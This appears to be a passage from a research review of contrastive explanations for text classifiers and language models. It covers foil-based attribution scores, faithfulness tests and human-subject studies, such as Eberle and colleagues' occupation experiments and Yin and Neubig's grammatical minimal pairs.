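The two explanations were more alike when the model was more certain. For each biography, Eberle and colleagues measured certainty as the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, and similarity as the rank correlation between the explanations. For RoBERTa with LRP, these measures correlated at 0.6 to 0.73.

They do not explain the link, but the subtraction suggests a reason. Let $\sigma_l$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the word scores for the predicted label and the foil, and $r$ the correlation between the two sets of scores. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the non-contrastive and contrastive scores is then

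$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_l - r\sigma_f}{\sqrt{\sigma_l^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2r\sigma_l\sigma_f}}$$

In a biography full of dental terms, the words give little evidence about the foil. If the foil's scores vary half as much as the predicted label's and are uncorrelated with them, $\rho$ is 0.89. In a biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon, many words raise both logits. If the two sets of scores vary equally and $r$ is 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.5.

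An average over a test set can therefore make the foil seem less important than it is. A model with almost 90% accuracy probably gives one label a very high probability for most biographies, and those biographies dominate the average. The explanations differ most when the predicted label and the foil have similar probabilities, which is also when a reader is most likely to ask why the model did not choose the foil.

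Certainty may also help explain why RoBERTa's correlations were higher on the animal texts, where it was right about 98% of the time. But certainty doesn't explain GPT-2's results, because GPT-2 was just as accurate on animals, yet the correlations for its small and base versions were slightly lower there than on occupations.

### Why T5 differs

Eberle and colleagues connect T5's low correlations with Yin and Neubig's finding that contrastive explanations are more informative for generated text, and suggest that foils are especially useful for generative models. The near-zero-sum argument from the sentiment tasks gives a more specific reason for the low correlations. That argument applies only to a new classification layer, which T5 lacks, so T5's logits for "nurse" and "physician" can share a large component that cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

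The formula allows a rough test. If the scores for the predicted label and the foil vary equally, it simplifies to

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

When each word's scores sum to zero over $K$ labels with equal variation, the average correlation between two labels' scores is $-1/(K-1)$. With five labels this is −0.25, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.79. Solving the formula for $r$ gives the values that the published correlations would imply:

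| Model | Published $\rho$, occupations | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | −0.55 to −0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | −0.10 to −0.22 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.71 to 0.23 |

These values are only approximate, because the published figures are rank correlations and the two sets of scores may not vary equally. Still, T5 is the only model with a positive $r$, meaning that the same words tend to raise both logits, as a large common part would make them do. GPT-2's $r$ is close to the value that a zero sum alone would give.

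RoBERTa's correlations are higher than a zero sum requires. This could be because most words that support the predicted label count about equally against all the other labels. The foil's scores would then be roughly the predicted label's scores multiplied by a small negative number, so subtracting them would barely change the ranking of the words.

The argument therefore fits the gap between T5 and the other two models, but it doesn't explain why RoBERTa and GPT-2 differ, since both had a new classification layer. There is also another possible explanation for T5. If the foil is the second choice, it is the label most likely to share evidence with the prediction, which would also raise $r$.

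Contrastive and non-contrastive explanations can correlate strongly even in models that generate words. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) examines systems that translate English speech and must choose a grammatical gender that the English does not mark. For translation into French, contrastive explanations based on a difference between the two gender forms correlated at 0.93 with non-contrastive ones. The correlation fell to 0.33 with a relative score for the same two forms, and the paper concludes that only the relative score identified features related to gender. Speech translation is a very different task from labelling biographies, but the result suggests that the correlation depends on how the comparison is computed as well as on the type of model.

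One could test the explanation for T5 by subtracting each word's average score over the five labels from its score for the predicted label. This subtraction removes what the labels share and leaves the contrastive scores unchanged. If the correlation then rose to GPT-2's level or above, the shared part would account for the gap.

### Do people explain contrastively by default?

Eberle and colleagues conclude, in both the preprint and the abstract of the version published in December 2023, that "humans do not necessarily explain in a contrastive manner". The claim is cautious, but the evidence for it is weak. Similar rationales in the two settings could mean that people ignored the alternatives in both, or that they compared the occupation with an alternative in both, whether or not the question named one.

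An implicit contrast could also explain why people marked more words in the plain setting. The instructions had told them that everyone in the study had one of five occupations, and silently ruling out all four alternatives would take more words than ruling out one. For example, people who mark "medical degree" to explain why someone is a surgeon do not seem to be thinking of physicians, but a medical degree does help distinguish a surgeon from a nurse or a psychologist.

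The instructions may account for part of the difference in length. Only the contrastive annotators were told to leave out words that pointed to the foil, and only they had passed a trial. The shorter rationales show that people can be selective when instructed to be, but they are little evidence of what people do without that instruction.

Research on causal explanation offers some evidence from outside text classification. Beller and Bender (2015), in *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, asked 111 students whether an object floats mainly because of the object or because of the liquid, and had them explain their answers. Some students first read about a contrasting case, such as a piece of coal that sinks in water. Of the explanations given after such a case, 64.4% made a comparison, compared with 35.5% of those given without one. So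 some people compare without being prompted, though most explanations given without a contrasting case did not do so explicitly. The 35.5% may overstate how often people compare in ordinary explanations, because the students had just chosen between two causes.

*The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* includes an experiment in which participants read about contrasting cases but answered a question that did not focus on the difference. The paper reports no effect of the contrast and suggests that people may give contrastive explanations because they are asked contrastive questions.

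Other evidence favours Miller. Besch and Gerstenberg cite a 2017 experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which people learned categories and explained why items belonged to them. The explanations implicitly contrasted the category with another, and this affected what people learned. This task is closer to labelling biographies than the task with floating objects is, because it is also about why something belongs in one category.

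A better test for biographies would keep the plain question and change the list of occupations. One group could see "surgeon" listed with "physician" and "dentist", and another could see it with "poet" and "accountant". If people explain without a foil, both groups should mark the same words. If they use an implicit foil, the first group should mark "medical degree" less often. The study by Eberle and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities because everyone saw the same five occupations.

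### Limits and later work

Eberle and colleagues stress that rationales show how people justify a label they have been given, not how they would reach it themselves. In the sentiment data, people had chosen the label before marking words, so the human results for the two datasets are not directly comparable. Eberle and colleagues also note that reducing a model's scores to a list of top words loses information, and that they did not test whether people find the explanations useful.

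They also note that all their datasets are in English and have few labels, some far apart in meaning, such as "dentist" and "psychologist". They expect that a task with hundreds of labels, many close in meaning, might give different results. The original BIOS would be closer to such a task, since it has more occupations and includes close pairs such as "attorney" and "paralegal".

No replication with current language models appears to have been published. The University of Copenhagen's record of Eberle and colleagues' paper lists only five Scopus citations. Two of the four researchers, Brandl and Eberle, have since studied newer models in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024). They asked versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and then list the words that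 supported the answer. Agreement between these lists and human rationales was mostly at a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 on English film reviews, but only 0.12 to 0.24 on claims about climate change, where the evidence is longer and more ambiguous. The study had no occupation data and did not ask people to explain a label against a foil.

They also found that, in these models, LRP often gave its highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, rather than to words that bear on the answer. A replication would need to exclude such tokens before selecting the top $k$. Otherwise, the comparison with people would partly measure how each model handles formatting.

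## Whether contrastive explanations are more faithful and more useful

A contrastive explanation might reflect the model more accurately than a non-contrastive one, agree better with evidence known in advance, or help people more. Each claim needs its own test because an explanation can be accurate without helping anyone, and people can find an explanation helpful even if it misrepresents the model.

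### Matching the test to the question

The result of a deletion test depends on which of the model's outputs the researchers measure. In the nurse example, the top two words are "patients" and "hospital" in the non-contrastive explanation, and "nursing" and "she" in the contrastive explanation with "physician" as the foil. Deleting them has these effects:

| Words deleted | Fall in the "nurse" logit | Fall in "nurse" minus "physician" |
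|---|---|---|
| patients, hospital | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| nursing, she | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The non-contrastive explanation does better on a test that measures the logit for "nurse", and the contrastive one on a test that measures the logit difference. Both explanations are exact for this linear classifier, so neither result shows that one is more faithful than the other. A test of contrastive scores should measure the logit difference because those scores divide up that difference.

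*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a more exact measure, infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced. It uses the scores $\phi$ to predict how much an output $s$ will fall when the input $x$ changes by $I$, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

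For single-word deletions in the nurse example, each explanation has an infidelity of 0 for the output it explains and 1.9 for the output the other explains. The infidelity is 1.9 in both cases because a word's non-contrastive and contrastive scores always differ by its score for the foil.

Measuring the predicted label's probability is a reasonable compromise with two labels, since the probability then depends only on the logit difference. With more labels, it depends on the logits of all of them. "Hospital" accounts for a third of the logit difference between "nurse" and "psychologist", but deleting it lowers the probability of "nurse" by only 0.04, because "physician" is more probable than "psychologist". A test based on probability would wrongly count this small drop against the explanation with "psychologist" as the foil.

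Faithfulness tests differ in more than the choice of output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several tests that are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept. Another test checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output, which some methods guarantee by design. The scores in a contrastive explanation may therefore add up to the logit difference but still divide it wrongly among the words.

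Deletion tests can also favour one set of scores because of how the scores are distributed. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), common tests may penalise some methods unfairly by removing different amounts of information for different methods. The paper corrects for the expected loss. A comparison of contrastive and non-contrastive scores may need the same correction, because subtracting the foil's scores can leave a few large scores and many near zero.

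A poor result may also mean that the test itself doesn't work. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checks for this on SST2 by taking sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deleting that word. If a sentence had a second sentiment word, that word would still carry the sentiment after the deletion. Removing a positive word should lower the logit difference between "positive" and "negative", so a test that misses this effect cannot be trusted on ordinary sentences.

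For transformers, contrastive scores are also harder to estimate accurately when a word's scores for the two labels are close. Suppose a word's true scores are 2.0 for the predicted label and 1.9 for the foil, and an attribution method can be wrong by up to 0.2 on each. Each single-label score is then off by at most about 10%, but the contrastive score could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, when its true value is 0.1. A method that is faithful enough for one logit may therefore not be faithful enough for a small difference between two.

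### Editing the text until the label changes

Deleting or masking words can produce unnatural text, so Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replaced the important words with fluent alternatives. They trained a second language model, an editor like the one Ross and colleagues used, to fill in blanks. For each text, they blanked out the 10% of tokens with the highest contrastive scores and used the editor to fill the gaps with words that suited the foil. If the classifier's prediction did not change, they blanked out another 10%, stopping at 50%. They considered an attribution method more faithful if it took fewer replacements to change the prediction.

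The edited texts were indeed more natural, judging by the probabilities the classifier assigned them. For a version of the language model Gemma-2b trained to follow instructions, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original SST2 sentences. Replacing words with a mask token made 93% to 99% of the texts unnatural, compared with only 1% to 11% for the editors. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, hardly any replacement method produced unnatural texts by this measure. Simple deletion may therefore be adequate for fine-tuned classifiers but not for prompted models.

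The next table shows the average percentage of tokens blanked out for the fine-tuned model, where lower is better. The averages use 200 texts from each dataset and the smallest editor. IMDB contains film reviews, and AG-News contains news articles in four categories.

| Contrastive method | SST2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
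| Gradient × Input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

On the sentiment tasks, the gradient norm and erasure clearly beat a random order, while KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did not. On AG-News, all the methods were close to a random order, and none consistently beat it. The differences were also smaller for the instruction-following model.

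The test may suit the gradient norm particularly well, because the norm measures sensitivity to changes in a token and the editor changes tokens. A neutral word that contributed nothing to the prediction can still be a good place to insert "not". KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients may have done poorly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled each label's scores separately before subtracting one set from the other.

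These are text classification tasks, so the results are directly relevant to language models that answer with a label. However, the results don't show whether contrastive scores are more faithful than single-label scores, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used every method contrastively. Running the same test with single-label scores would be a simple way to find out.

### Agreement with the model, the data and earlier runs

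Some attribution methods give different scores each time they run. One is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's output on randomly altered inputs. Conti and colleagues use weight of evidence to measure whether repeated runs support a hypothesis about which features matter. If a hypothesis names $k$ features and a share $\hat p$ of the runs selects exactly those features, the weight of evidence is

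$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} - \log\frac{2^{-k}}{1-2^{-k}}$$

The second term is the prior log odds, assuming that every combination of relevant features is equally likely. The result is 1.4 + 1.1 = 2.5 if 40 of 50 runs select the two features in the hypothesis, and infinite if all 50 do.

An experiment by Conti and colleagues with artificial data shows why agreement with known evidence is different from faithfulness. They created three informative features and seven redundant ones, which mixed the informative features with noise, and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. When the noise was low, LIME's explanations agreed much better with the forest's ranking of the features than with the list of informative features, because the forest relied on the redundant ones. At moderate noise levels, they agreed better with the list than with the forest. Conti and colleagues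 suggest that LIME was sampling too wide a region around each input, which made its explanations unfaithful even though they looked more correct.

They also tested the hypothesis that sex and ticket class were the two most important features for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. LIME selected these two features in every run for 27 of 50 passengers and supported the hypothesis less strongly for the other 23. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values and gave the same answer in every run, selected them for 23 of the 50. SHAP could still be right, since a pattern that holds for passengers in general need not explain each prediction.

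When Conti and colleagues used each method's average scores as the hypothesis, the test measured stability instead. Across four datasets, SHAP selected the same features in every run for 25 to 50 of the 50 cases per dataset, compared with 0 to 11 for LIME. A stable method can still be wrong. Gradient × Input and LRP give the same scores every time for a fixed model and text, whether or not a foil is involved, so we can learn little about the value of contrast from stability. The study also used tabular data rather than text.

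### Grammatical minimal pairs

Yin and Neubig made the best direct comparison of contrastive and non-contrastive scores against known evidence, using next-word prediction. Their sentence pairs differ in one word, and only one version is grammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping" can continue with "themselves" but not "herself". The deciding word, "teenagers", can be found automatically with simple grammatical rules. They checked how highly each explanation ranked this word for two language models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion.

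One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence scores 1 if the deciding word comes first in the ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. These are the averages of the published scores over 11 types of sentence:

| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
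| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random order | 0.57 | | 0.57 | |

The foil improved the average for every method and both models, although some gains were tiny. Without a foil, several methods were hardly better than a random order.

The gain was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the predicted word. With Gradient × Input on GPT-2, adding the foil raised the score from 0.50 to 0.86 for sentences like the one about the teenagers, where the deciding word was about three tokens away. When the deciding word came immediately before the predicted word, as in "this mouse", adding the foil lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.51.

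This drop matters less than it seems to, because single-label Gradient × Input tends to give the preceding token the highest score in any sentence. A method that always chose the preceding token would score a perfect 1 on "this mouse" without revealing anything about the model. The pattern suggests that contrast helps by lowering the scores of tokens that matter for any continuation, but it can also lower the score of a nearby word that decides between the prediction and the foil.

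The evidence in this test is contrastive. "Teenagers" explains why the pronoun is "themselves" rather than "herself", but not why the next word is a pronoun. A single-label explanation has to account for both, so it could rank "teenagers" low and still be faithful. The results show that contrastive scores better answer a contrastive question, not that they are more faithful in general.

The rules can also miss relevant evidence. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two types of sentence from their follow-up study because many began with phrases like "many people". Either word could lead a model to choose "have" over "has", but the rule counted only "people". They also found that, in GPT-2, the deciding words tended to contribute less to the logit difference when the model preferred the ungrammatical form. This is modest evidence of faithfulness because it links the scores to the model's successes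 and failures.

Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by the similarity of their contrastive explanations. When the predicted word was "he", for example, one group consisted of female pronouns such as "she" and "herself". A similar analysis of an occupation classifier could show which of the 26 foils have similar explanations, so that readers would need to see only one explanation from each group.

These results probably overstate the benefit for classifiers like RoBERTa. Much of the evidence that contrast removes in next-word prediction is about grammar, and a classifier with a fixed set of labels doesn't have to decide what kind of word comes next. The results are more relevant to T5 and prompted models.

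### Guessing what the model will write

Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself", and guessed which one GPT-2 preferred. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 word pairs, giving 4,000 judgements across all students. For each pair, the student saw either no explanation or one type of explanation for GPT-2's actual choice. GPT-2 was right in half of the sentences, so a student who always chose the correct word would have done no better than chance.

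| Explanation | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × Input, no foil | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × Input, with foil | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. Each row covers 800 judgements, so the gain is 12 or 13 correct guesses. Even with a foil, students did little better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable.

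The statistical evidence is also weak. An analysis that allowed for differences between students and word pairs estimated the gain at 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050. It is unclear when the foil helped, because the table shows the gain mainly on sentences where GPT-2 was wrong, while the same type of analysis found a significant gain only where GPT-2 was right. Including a foil also raised the share of erasure explanations that students rated useful by 18 points, far more than it improved their guesses.

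The task favours contrastive explanations because the students had to choose between two words, and the explanation compared those two. Evidence that supported both words equally could not help them. If they had had to guess the next word without options, that shared evidence might have been more useful than the contrast. Similarly, a contrastive explanation of "nurse" against "physician" should help someone who has narrowed the choice to those two occupations, but perhaps not someone choosing among all 27.

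For a sentiment classifier with two labels, even a gain of 1.5 points is unlikely, because readers would see almost the same highlighted words with or without a foil. A benefit is more likely when the labels are similar and the contrastive and non-contrastive explanations differ, as they did for T5 on medical occupations. No study described so far has tested this with readers.

### Learning from the comparison

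The strongest evidence that contrast helps people comes from research on decision support. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommends pilates. The one-sided explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

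A model trained on other people's answers predicted the foil. Buçinca and colleagues found the relevant differences by giving each feature of an exercise a weight and subtracting the foil's weighted features from those of the recommended exercise, the same subtraction as in the nurse example. GPT-4 then turned the differences into sentences.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with the AI's help, and finally another five alone. The last five measured how much they had learned, after an adjustment for their initial performance:

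| Help received | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

The predicted foil's advantage over one-sided explanations was statistically significant, but its advantage over a random foil was not (p = 0.09), so the study gives only weak evidence that a good foil matters. Surprisingly, using the participant's own answer as the foil did not work better, even though it was the foil they had in mind. Participants in that group also felt less competent and less free to choose, perhaps because they kept getting feedback from the AI that their answers were wrong.

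Contrastive explanations did not improve participants' decisions while the AI was helping them. Participants chose correctly 56% of the time with contrastive explanations that used the predicted foil and 58% with one-sided explanations. When the AI was wrong, both groups followed its advice 58% of the time. In those cases the foil was an even worse choice than the recommendation, so the comparison made the wrong recommendation look good. The same could happen with a text classifier if an explanation compared a wrong label with a less plausible foil.

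These results apply only partly to text classifiers. The participants learned about exercise rather than how the AI worked, and the explanations were sentences with added facts rather than scores for words. A list of words that favour "nurse" over "physician" would teach a reader less. The study is more useful as evidence for choosing a foil by anticipating what people are likely to think, which may differ from the classifier's second choice.

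### What practitioners made of the scores

The interview study by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues comes closer to explaining a classifier's prediction. They asked ten practitioners why the classifier had ruled out some news categories, and watched how the practitioners used the explanations. The classifier was a random forest that used 59 features of each article, such as its length, links and sentiment, rather than the words themselves.

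Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused negative weights of evidence with negative feature values. A contrastive explanation of text could cause a similar misunderstanding. In the nurse example, "patients" has a score of −0.2 against "physician". A reader might conclude that mentioning patients makes "nurse" less likely in general, although the word strongly raises the logit for "nurse" and raises the logit for "physician" only slightly more. Showing both single-label scores next to the contrastive score would make this clear.

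All ten participants switched between scores for single features and scores for groups of related features, and many asked for an easier way to switch. Those who spent longer on the 40-minute tutorial tended to give more accurate answers. Some of the most experienced participants did not expect to use the tool in their own work because they already had ways to check predictions, but they thought it could help explain predictions to less experienced users.
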